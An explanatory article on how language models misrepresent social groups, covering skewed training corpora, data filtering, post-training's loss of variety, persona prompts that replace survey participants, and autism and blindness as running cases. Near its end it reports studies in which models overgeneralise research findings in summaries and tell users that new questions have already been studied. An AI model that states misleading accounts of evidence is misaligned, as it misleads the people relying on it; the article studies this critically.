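# How language models misrepresent social groups: skewed samples, disputed baselines and the case of autism

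## What does it mean for a language model to misrepresent a group?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about social groups, often their own, such as disabled people, ethnic minorities, women or older people. A model misrepresents a group when its output gives a wrong picture of the people in it, which can happen even when every sentence is true.

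Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give an example from the summer of 2023. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for its thoughts on immigration, answering as a person with impaired vision living in America. GPT-4 replied that it perceived the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", and that its perspective was rooted in sounds, words and feelings. The reply resembles a sighted person's guess at what blindness is like. A person with impaired vision may be unable to make out a news photograph, but hardly any sighted American bases an opinion on immigration on what the border looks like. Opinions come from politics, family, work and reading, and there is no obvious reason why blind Americans should differ.

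### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers start with a training corpus, the text from which a model learns to predict words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a public notice on model training that it uses public web pages, datasets from other parties, some material from users, and data it generates itself. Software splits the text into tokens, short chunks that are often a common word or part of one. The model goes through the corpus predicting each next token, and after each round the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability.

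The penalty for a prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If 70 per cent of the sentences that begin with "Blind people are" continue the same way, the best prediction gives that continuation a probability of 70 per cent. The penalty does not depend on whether the sentences are true or who wrote them.

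Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model generates several answers to one prompt, human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and further training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Developers also train the model on examples of good answers and on written principles. Post-training changes how the model's output treats a group, usually by making it more polite. But reviewers from outside the group can often judge only whether an answer sounds right.

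A finished model can give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, explains that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model could complete "My blind neighbour works as a" with "teacher" at 60 per cent, "musician" at 30 or "lawyer" at 10. Over a hundred tries, about sixty answers will say "teacher". A setting called temperature, T, makes the probabilities more or less even: the software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so "lawyer" never appears. One striking answer is therefore weak evidence about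 a model. GPT-4's remark about the border illustrates a fault, but only a count over many answers can establish how common that fault is.

### Samples and the people they leave out

In statistics, a population is everyone a claim is about, and a sample is the part of that population that somebody observed. Selection bias arises when the way people enter the sample is related to the subject of the study.

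Suppose a library with 1,000 members changes its opening hours. Fifty members dislike the change, and 30 of them put a note in the suggestion box. Of the 950 who do not mind, ten write a note. A librarian who reads only the notes will find that three in four are complaints, although only one member in twenty is unhappy. Collecting notes for another year will not correct this, because the proportion of complaints will stay about the same.

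People who write in public about belonging to a group are seldom typical of it, and some of what members write never reaches a model's training corpus. Anthropic's web crawler, for instance, skips password-protected pages, where a closed support group would hold its conversations. Much of the text about a group also comes from people outside it (the out-group) rather than its members (the in-group). Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that a passage that names an identity is at least as likely to have an out-group author as an in-group one, and the text rarely carries a label showing which.

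### Ways of getting a group wrong

A language model most plainly misrepresents a group when it makes a false claim about it. "Deaf people cannot hold a driving licence" is untrue in Britain and the United States, and anyone can look it up. Many claims are harder to check because they don't include a quantity. "Autistic people avoid parties" is a generic statement, which could mean that all autistic people avoid parties, that most do, or just that a larger share of them do than of other people.

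A model can also mislead by applying a true average to an individual. Disabled adults are less likely than other adults to have a paid job, so if a model knows only that someone uses a wheelchair, it has some reason to think she is less likely to have one. But it shouldn't state as fact that she has no job, or keep assuming so after she mentions her colleagues.

Misportrayal means describing a group more as outsiders do than as its members describe themselves. GPT-4's answer about the border looks like an example. The fault lies in the emphasis, so checking each sentence for accuracy will not find it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson note that carers and relatives have often pressed for medical treatment of autism, and that in the process people neglected autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma. A model that reproduced the relatives' emphasis would misportray autistic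 people even if it made no factual errors.

Flattening occurs when a model's output shows less variety within a group than its members do. In the same 2023 tests, models answering as non-binary people often made the same complaint, that others ignored their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more varied answers, and one of them used both "he" and "they". A researcher can detect flattening only by comparing many answers, because each answer might fit some member of the group even when all of them are alike.

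Misportrayal and flattening can occur separately. A model that reproduced the whole range of sighted people's ideas about blindness would give varied answers but still misportray blind people. If it always repeated one blind writer's account instead, it would flatten the group, even though the account was authentic.

A description can flatter a group and still misrepresent it, so a test that counts only insults will miss some misrepresentation. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, use the term positive idealisation for portraying marginalised people only through flattering traits. Such portrayals leave out the group's difficulties and its variety. The paper cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 characterised Black women with words such as "strength" and "resilience", which sound like compliments but have a history of being offered as a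 supposed solution to poverty and inequality. Similarly, disabled people use the term "inspiration porn" for media stories that present a disabled person chiefly to inspire a non-disabled audience. If a model describes every blind person as courageous, it is wrong about those who are timid, and it leaves out difficulties such as websites that don't work with screen readers.

Bombieri and colleagues suspect that some of this is overcompensation, with safeguards against negative bias making a model's descriptions unrealistically positive. They mostly write "people with disabilities" but acknowledge that others prefer "disabled people". People also disagree about whether to say "people with autism" or "autistic people".

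### When a difference is a harm

Representational harm is harm done by how people are depicted. A chatbot that describes disabled people as burdens causes this kind of harm even if nobody loses a job as a result. Researchers distinguish it from allocational harm, which is the denial of a job, loan or service, as when software rejects disabled applicants.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, make the definition more precise by separating what a system's output does from the harm that results. They take this distinction from the philosophy of language, where "Can you pass the salt?" is a request and the arrival of the salt is its effect. The output may stereotype a group by treating its members as all alike, as different from everybody else, and as real members only if they have the stereotyped trait. It may instead demean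 the group, or erase it by denying that it exists or that its differences matter. The harm, on their account, is that the output further entrenches a social hierarchy in which some groups have less power, status or opportunity. Praise can also do this, and their examples of demeaning statements include the claim that a group are "so brave in the face of so much adversity".

Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when the system produces the text, so observing readers can do little to confirm or refute it. In a 2024 taxonomy that they discuss, Chien and Danks locate the harm in people's thoughts, feelings and stress, which researchers can at least try to measure.

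A measured difference between groups, such as a model writing longer answers about women than about men, does not by itself establish harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent. They wrote that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process", meaning that it rests on a judgement about how things ought to be. They therefore asked researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, to whom, and why.

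Treating groups differently is sometimes correct. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) imagine a clothing shop that bans headwear for staff. American employment law requires reasonable accommodation of religious practice, so the shop might refuse to allow an interviewee's baseball cap but not a hijab. A language model that treated the two alike would give bad legal advice. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks (standard tests for models) that the researchers reviewed took equal treatment of groups as the ideal.

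The researchers call the headwear question descriptive because the facts settle it. They call other questions normative because the answers depend on a value. One example involves two men who visit a lawyer, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair. The question is which man it would be more harmful to assume didn't understand the discussion. The researchers consider the assumption about the wheelchair user worse because it matches a stereotype, and they accept that people with other values may want a different test.

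Equal treatment guards against arbitrary discrimination, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* But their tests of ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, suggest that models often use it as a shortcut. In most combinations of model and test, models were best at recognising relevant differences when they first had to decide whether group membership mattered.

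Anyone who calls an output harmful therefore needs to say what a better one would look like. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of erasure. A critic has to specify, among other things, what information the output should reflect, an alternative output, and the unjust pattern that the alternative would do less to reproduce. For example, a translation that omits someone's nationality does not erase it if the original never mentioned it.

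The same steps apply to GPT-4's answer about the border. The alternative would be for the model to mention eyesight no more often than blind Americans do when asked about immigration. The pattern is the long history of sighted people speaking for blind people, including research that blindfolded sighted volunteers instead of recruiting blind ones. The baseline, the standard against which a critic judges the model's output wrong, is what blind Americans say for themselves. The facts are enough of a baseline for judging a claim false, but judging flattening requires measuring the spread of opinion among the group's members.

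### Describing, speaking as, and advising

These failures occur in three settings. In the simplest, a user asks a model to describe a group, perhaps for a school essay or out of curiosity about a new colleague. The user may have no other source, so they may not question a false claim or a loose generic statement.

A model can also speak as a member of the group. An instruction to do this is called a persona prompt. The one that produced the border answer was "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America". Some researchers and companies use models prompted this way in place of survey participants. Misportrayal and flattening matter most here, and are also easiest to test, because real members of the group can answer the same question.

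In the remaining setting, a model advises a member of the group. A user says "I am autistic" and asks whether to go to a cousin's wedding. The reply may not describe autistic people at all. If the model recommends staying at home more often after such a disclosure than without one, it may be relying on an average or a stereotype, or it may be making a sensible allowance for what the user has said. The user cannot easily tell which, because they don't see the answer the model would have given somebody else.

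## How does a skewed sample of text become a claim about everyone in a group?

A language model's account of a group starts with whoever writes about that group in public. For autism, that includes autistic people, parents of autistic children, charities, doctors and journalists, and they do not all use the same words in the same way.

In *Who Tweets for the autistic community?*, Akbulut and Bird (2025) measured part of this difference on Twitter (now X). In 2022 they collected tweets from 10,687 people whose profiles identified them as autistic, 10,827 parents of autistic children, 134 organisations that presented themselves as autistic self-advocacy groups, and 137 other autism organisations. They used another 5.1 million tweets, from people outside these groups, as a common background for comparison.

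The researchers trained a simple language model on the background tweets and then continued training a separate copy on each group's tweets. The model represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. If charities and parents both tended to write "autism" near "treatment", and autistic people wrote it near "identity", the charities' numbers for "autism" would be closer to the parents'. The researchers compared thousands of words under 48 different settings. In every setting, the self-advocacy groups' usage was closer to that of autistic people, and the other organisations' usage was closer to that of parents. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the pattern disappeared.

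The safer reading of Akbulut and Bird's result is that organisations not led by autistic people lean towards parents more than autistic-led organisations do. Akbulut and Bird conclude more than this, that organisations not led by autistic people write more like parents than like autistic people. But both halves of their result come from a single number, which measures how much more one kind of organisation leans towards parents than the other. That number would also be positive if all the organisations wrote more like autistic people and the autistic-led ones did so to a greater degree. The effect is also small, about 0.015 of a standard deviation.

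The autistic people in the sample were unusual too. All of them had mentioned autism in a public profile and tweeted about it, so many were probably advocates. Akbulut and Bird cite estimates that about a third of adults diagnosed in childhood have severe difficulties with communication, and such people are unlikely to tweet much. Some parents complain that self-advocacy groups overlook them. A corpus that dropped the parents' tweets and kept the advocates' would therefore be skewed in a different way. CRAE's *Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (2025), a plain-language summary from an autism research team at University College London, adds that errors in the automatic classification could have affected the result.

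A group's share of a training corpus depends on how much text it contributes rather than how many people it includes. The 137 organisations contributed 557,554 tweets, more than the 474,149 from over ten thousand autistic people. Part of that imbalance is an artefact of sampling, because the researchers collected organisations' recent tweets on any subject but collected individuals' tweets only if they mentioned autism. But an organisation with paid staff can post every day, which most individuals don't do.

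A model also learns little about a group from a text unless the text names or otherwise identifies that group. If an autistic woman reviews a restaurant and doesn't mention autism, her review adds little to the model's picture of autistic people. Wang and colleagues, who produced GPT-4's answer about the border, base their theoretical argument for misportrayal on this difference between text written by a group's members and text that names the group. They expect the problem to be worst for groups that outsiders name most often. White people, for example, seldom mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so much of the text that calls somebody White comes from other people.

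### What reaches the corpus

Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus of 365 million documents from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. Google's collection of patents supplied more text than any other site. In a sample of pages, about 51 per cent came from servers in the United States. India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but the sample held only 3.4 per cent as many pages from servers in India as from American ones, and only 0.03 per cent as many from servers in Nigeria. Server location is a rough guide to where writers live, since a Nigerian writer may well use an American host.

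Text that appears to be by members of a group can also come from elsewhere. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans use. Software identified it in just 0.007 per cent of documents in RedPajama, one of the general-purpose corpora. Even that figure may be too high, because when three native speakers read a sample of the documents the software had picked out from C4, another of the corpora, they found features of the variety in fewer than half.

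The readers also thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51 per cent of the C4 texts that did contain such features. Most of the texts they doubted did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the variety on social media, so a model trained on this material learns partly from imitations. About 12 per cent of the C4 documents that the software selected overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are authentic but not representative of everyday speech.

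### What filters remove

Developers then discard much of the text they have collected, for good reason. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering for quality improved models on nearly all tasks, even though it left less text to train on. But a filter has to rely on signs of quality or offensiveness that software can detect, and those signs appear more often in some groups' writing than in others'.

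The crudest filter is a list of banned words, which cannot distinguish a slur from a discussion of that slur by the people it targets. C4's makers deleted every document that contained any word from such a list, about 30 million in all. Dodge and colleagues found that this disproportionately removed African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people.

Other filters compare each document with examples of good writing. GPT-3's developers trained one to recognise text that resembled sources such as Wikipedia. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites research in which this filter rated text as high quality more often if it came from wealthier, urban and larger schools. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the ratings from such filters do not match other signs of quality, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize.

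In tests by Deas and colleagues, 13 of 16 automatic filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. Most of them treated transcripts of ordinary conversation better than lyrics or tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, so the researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter.

Whether filtering removes a larger share of the mentions of women or of men depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive and counted the mentions of real people that each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 12.7 per cent for Western women and 15.1 per cent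 for Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That mostly holds for the word lists and toxicity classifiers, but the quality filters removed far more text and a larger share of the mentions of men. Nearly four-fifths of the mentions were of men before any filtering.

These figures cover dialect, gender and origin, so they can't show how much writing by autistic people filtering removes. Outsiders would find it hard to measure this amount for the leading models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones seldom disclose the filtering code or its results. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering for harmful content.

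### What training learns from the mixture

Once the corpus is fixed, a short formula describes what a model will learn about a trait from text that carries a group's name:

p(trait | label) = w_in × p_in + w_out × p_out

The left side is the share of texts with the label that attribute the trait to the group's members. Members wrote a share w_in of all texts with the label, and outsiders wrote the rest, w_out. p_in and p_out are how often members and outsiders, respectively, mention the trait in them.

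In an invented group, exactly half the members avoid parties. Members' own texts reflect this: 50 per cent describe somebody who avoids parties and the rest describe somebody who enjoys them. Outsiders find the avoidance more noticeable and mention it in 80 per cent of their texts. They also write 70 per cent of all the texts, so the share of texts that describe party avoidance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. A model that learns this corpus perfectly will complete a sentence about a member with party avoidance 71 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 50 per cent and nobody has lied.

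The formula also shows how filtering can affect the estimate. If a filter deletes half the members' texts and none of the outsiders', the members' share falls from 30 per cent to about 18, and the figure for party avoidance rises from 71 per cent to about 75. In this example the filter increases the error, but most of the error was there before filtering.

Real corpora seem to leave traces of this kind in models. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, 294,000 questions that made it choose between two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. "Jewish" and "Arab" were among the most polarised, with answers favouring "Jewish". In C4, part of the model's training data, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times*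 and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so it depended on the source. This correlation in one old model can't prove that C4 caused the answers.

### Does predicting text flatten a group by itself?

The mixture formula accounts for misportrayal but not flattening, because a model that gives one answer 71 per cent of the time still gives the other 29 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that flattening results from the training penalty, called cross-entropy. In their view, it rewards a model for producing the more likely text, which erases differences within a group, such as those between Black and White women.

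The arithmetic does not support this, because cross-entropy increases when a model overstates the probability of the most common answer. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives party avoidance a probability of 71 per cent has an average penalty of 0.60 on the invented corpus. If it exaggerates to 94 per cent, the average rises to 0.86, because the penalty is large each time a text describes somebody who enjoys parties. At 99 per cent the average is 1.34, and at 100 per cent it is infinite.

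Part of their argument still holds. If Black women wrote or featured in a small share of the texts about women, a model prompted to speak as a woman would rarely sound like one of them, because it would be matching the corpus. Real models also only approximate the best prediction, and they have the least to learn from where text is scarce. But this would under-represent a subgroup in proportion to the text, and Wang and colleagues report a stronger effect, with models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure in their tests.

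All four models in those tests (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) had been through post-training, meaning further training after learning to predict text, so none was a base model. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was trained on a set of assistant answers with the moralising ones removed, so it can show how a model behaves without safety training, but not without any post-training. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of learning to predict text from the effect of later training. Wang and colleagues suspect that alignment made the GPT models' answers especially flat, and they limit their theoretical claim to training that maximises the likelihood of online text.

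### What post-training does to variety

Researchers need the same model before and after post-training to separate the two effects. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs, one from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo 3, on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Each model answered many times in its own words as a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options.

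The base models came closer than the post-trained models to the real spread of opinion in every comparison. Matching the Americans' answers would require moving 25 to 27 per cent of a base model's replies to a different option, compared with 37 to 46 per cent of a post-trained model's. On this measure, the base models did little or no better than an equal division of replies among the four options, which would have given an error of 27 per cent. They clearly beat an equal division on a second measure, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. The post-trained models' replies repeated one another's wording far more, even though the researchers had raised those models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

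The models still had the information after post-training. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, the post-trained models usually did better than their base versions. Claude Opus 4.6, the only leading commercial model in the study, had the lowest error, at 14 per cent. A model can therefore describe a group's disagreements fairly when asked for percentages and still produce a hundred near-identical members of that group. Whether the largest models show the same trade-off is unknown, because their developers do not release the base versions.

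Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one small Olmo 3 model through each stage. They generated 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions went through the usual sequence of imitating example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful results. One kept 38 per cent of the base model's variety and the other 34 per cent. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent on average.

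The training data seem to matter a great deal. In the version that kept 38 per cent, nearly all of the loss came at the first stage, when it learned from about 2.3 million worked answers generated by just two other models. The sample behind the model's behaviour at that stage was no longer a sample of people. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested moral and political topics, this version lost 78 per cent. A reader might not notice, because the answers made the same points in vocabulary that was as varied as before, or more so.

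Human raters can also contribute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour typical text because familiar phrasing is easier to read and feels more trustworthy. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to receive the higher helpfulness score.

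They then worked out what this preference does to a model. Let the reward for an answer be its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting away from the base model, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best policy under these rules gives each answer a probability proportional to

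(base probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the raters find two answers equally useful, usefulness cancels out and only the exponent γ is left. Any preference the raters have for typical text makes γ greater than one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ.

In the invented example, the model starts with a probability of 71 per cent for party avoidance and 29 per cent for enjoyment. Raters from outside the group cannot tell which is more accurate, so they score the two as equally useful. Suppose α is twice β, so γ is three. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.358 and 0.024, and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 94 per cent and 6 per cent. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of 1/3 would give the same result. The outsiders' emphasis raised the figure for party avoidance from 50 to 71 per cent, and the raters' mild preference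 for familiar answers then raised it by slightly more, to about 94 per cent, although no one in the process held a view about the group.

The cube is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but they measured typicality as an average per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Their figures therefore confirm the direction of the effect but can't be put straight into the formula to predict its size. Raters' taste also can't explain the Olmo model that lost most of its variety before any training on preference data. Using models as raters may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research in which model judges also favoured text that was easy for them to predict.

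Post-training may reduce useful variety less than it appears to, because base models produce a lot of nonsense, and nonsense is varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and found that post-training increased the variety of meaning, mainly because more of the outputs were valid. Karouzos and colleagues' results partly agree. On one programming test, only 38 per cent of the lost variety was a real narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from models making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent was real narrowing. Researchers cannot make this correction for a question such as what it is like to be autistic, because no automatic check can sort valid answers from mistakes, so they have to compare the models' answers with those of real people.

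"Variety" can also mean either differences between answers or the range of viewpoints within one answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews a study in which alignment made a model's answers more alike but increased the number of viewpoints in each one. Such a model may give a balanced list of views when asked once what autistic people think about parties, but produce nearly identical people when a researcher asks it to simulate a hundred autistic participants.

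### What a group label calls up

When a prompt names a group, the model draws on the training text that used that name. If post-training makes likely outputs even more likely, the model can exaggerate how the group differs from everyone else and understate how its members differ from each other.

In the invented example, suppose that texts about people in general mention avoiding parties 40 per cent of the time. The gap between the group and people in general is then 31 percentage points in the corpus. Cubing the odds raises the group's figure from 71 to 94 per cent and lowers the general figure from 40 to 23, so the gap more than doubles, to 71 points. This happens because the two figures lie on opposite sides of 50 per cent. If they were 90 and 80 per cent, cubing the odds would push both close to 100 and shrink the gap to about 1 point.

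Grief-Albert and colleagues found roughly the same doubling in real models. They prompted models to answer as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes, and measured how far apart the groups' answers were. The post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among Americans. The base models shrank the differences to about 70 per cent of their real size, but were better at reproducing which groups resemble each other.

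The match with the invented figures doesn't prove that sharpening is responsible. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training may instead narrow a model to a single character, the helpful assistant, and that its answers as a Republican are that character's impression of one, but they leave the question open. Four of the six groups were political or ideological, and the survey was about economics, where such groups differ a lot. We can't assume the same doubling for disabled people, whose opinions are much harder to predict from their label.

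### From a studied sample to "autistic people"

A user who asks about autistic people usually gets sentences rather than a probability, and these often rest on research, from the corpus or from a paper the model is summarising. Suppose 28 of 40 autistic university students told a researcher they had avoided parties that term. The summary "autistic people avoid parties" drops the number, changes the past tense to the present, and extends a finding about students to autistic children, pensioners and people who do not speak.

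*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how often models overgeneralise by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A summary counted as overgeneralised if it introduced a generic statement, a present-tense claim or a recommendation where the original had been more restrained. Across all models, the odds of such a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic statement.

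DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while summaries by the Claude models of the time did not differ significantly from the originals. Experts who had summarised the same medical articles for doctors overgeneralised less than most of the models. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

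Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when the prompt was a plain request, and 80 when it told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent, but a low temperature also makes a model's answers about a group more alike.

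This study measured overgeneralisation against the original text rather than the truth. Over half of the 200 abstracts already drew a broad conclusion, so researchers do some of the overgeneralising themselves. Generic statements are also sometimes justified, and they are easier to read than a list of percentages.

Why models overuse generics is less clear. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models consistently rated generic scientific claims higher than laypeople did, which the study suggests could explain the overuse in summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by pointing to established knowledge or a consensus. But a finding can be well established as an average and still be a poor guide to individuals. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) finds that models' acceptance of a generic statement depends partly on how common the trait is in the category and partly on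 how well it distinguishes the category from others. The study leaves statements about social groups for future work, but if the same holds for them, a model could accept "autistic people avoid parties" when only half of autistic people do, provided far fewer non-autistic people do.

Newer models still tend to overstate existing research more widely. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. When required to give a direct judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98 per cent as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems in the study had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between direct judgements and ordinary answers, and across a wider set of 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps. When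 Zyskind supplied papers that had answered a question, the models reported this correctly in 88 to 100 per cent of ordinary answers, so most of their errors overstated what is known.

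## Do models sound like members of a group or like outsiders?

Surveys are expensive and work least well for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, note that one round of a major American opinion panel contains only about thirty Black Republicans. Prompting a model to adopt a persona can produce a thousand simulated ones for almost nothing. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), persona prompting is the main way to create these "synthetic users", and political pollsters, marketing researchers and consumer researchers all use it. The method works only if the model answers roughly as members of the group would.

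### An experiment with members and imitators

Wang and colleagues, whose tests produced the answer about the border, compared models' answers with those of group members and outsiders. They recruited 3,200 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated them. In July and August 2023 the researchers also collected 100 answers per question and identity from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

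One question was "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?", which only members of the group can answer from experience. Others asked for political opinions on topics where an earlier election survey had found the largest differences between the groups. The researchers also set annotation tasks, in which people label or rewrite text, for example by judging whether a message is offensive.

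Everyone answered in their own words, so the answers were hard to compare. The researchers first removed phrases such as "as a woman", so that the label itself would not affect the result. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For each answer that GPT-4 gave as a person with impaired vision, they found the closest of the 100 answers from people with impaired vision and the closest of the 100 imitations. If the nearest imitation was reliably closer, the model sounded more like an outsider.

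Any measure of similarity between paragraphs involves arbitrary choices, so the researchers used six. Two used the distance to the nearest answer, one based on meaning and the other on shared words and word pairs. Another two averaged the distance to all 100 answers. The last two used five-point ratings of each answer, such as how hard it made life in the group seem. One compared the average ratings and the other compared their whole spread. A pattern that appears on most of the six measures is less likely to be caused by the choice of method.

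Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the imitators than to the members.

| Persona | Life in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 (75%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
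| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 (67%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |

The models' tendency to sound more like outsiders was therefore weaker on politics for White people and people with impaired vision, but not for non-binary people. It also appeared on the political questions in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. It did not appear in the annotation tasks, because changing the identity made little difference to human or model answers.

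All three groups in the table fit Wang and colleagues' idea that the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders name most often. Outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision, for example. But Wang and colleagues did not test the idea by counting who writes about whom.

On the five-point scale, imitators of the racial groups made life sound harder than members did, and the models made it sound harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated the hardship more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

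The counts are weaker evidence than they look. All six measures use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 amounts to far fewer than 23 separate confirmations. The counts also show only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. For many identities, members and imitators did not differ significantly from each other, so it means little that a model's answers were slightly closer to one group's.

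Some participants also seem to have had a language model write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and estimated that a model had written 8 of the 100 imitations of women, but none of the women's own answers. The estimates for non-binary people were 6 of the imitations and 2 of the answers from non-binary people themselves. The researchers could not reliably filter these out, so they left them in. GPT-4's text probably resembles other machine-written text, so a few such answers could make the imitators seem closer to GPT-4 than they were, especially on the nearest-answer measures. Nobody made the same check for White people or people with impaired vision.

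### Attempts to get more lifelike answers

Flattening appeared more consistently, for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the scale's five points in 100 answers.

Raising the temperature, the setting that makes less likely words more common, did not solve this. The researchers tested GPT-4 at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and at 1.4 it produced nonsense. Its answers at 1.4 were as varied as people's on a measure that counts unusual words and phrases, which are common in nonsense, but were still less varied on the other three measures.

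The researchers replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre for Black and White men and women. A name may lead a model towards text by members of a group instead of text about them, because text on the web often appears beside its author's name but seldom states the author's race. Names usually moved the answers for Black personas closer to those of real Black men and women, though not all the way. Llama-2 answering as a Black man was among the exceptions. Names helped White personas less, and they cannot help with blind or non-binary personas because a name does not reveal either identity.

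A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas may not need an identity label. Wang and colleagues asked models questions such as what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might cause. Some prompts specified a race, gender, age or disability, while others specified things like a star sign, a personality type or a random list of hobbies and pets. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without a prompt that named a sensitive identity.

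### Objections to replacing people

Wang and colleagues also object that if a model replaces members of a group but sounds like outsiders imitating them, outsiders are once again speaking for that group. The researchers connect this to W. E. B. Du Bois's idea of double consciousness, in which members of a marginalised group come to see themselves through the eyes of the dominant one.

Flattening does the most damage to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike. A company that consulted only the model would not learn that the members of such a group differ from one another.

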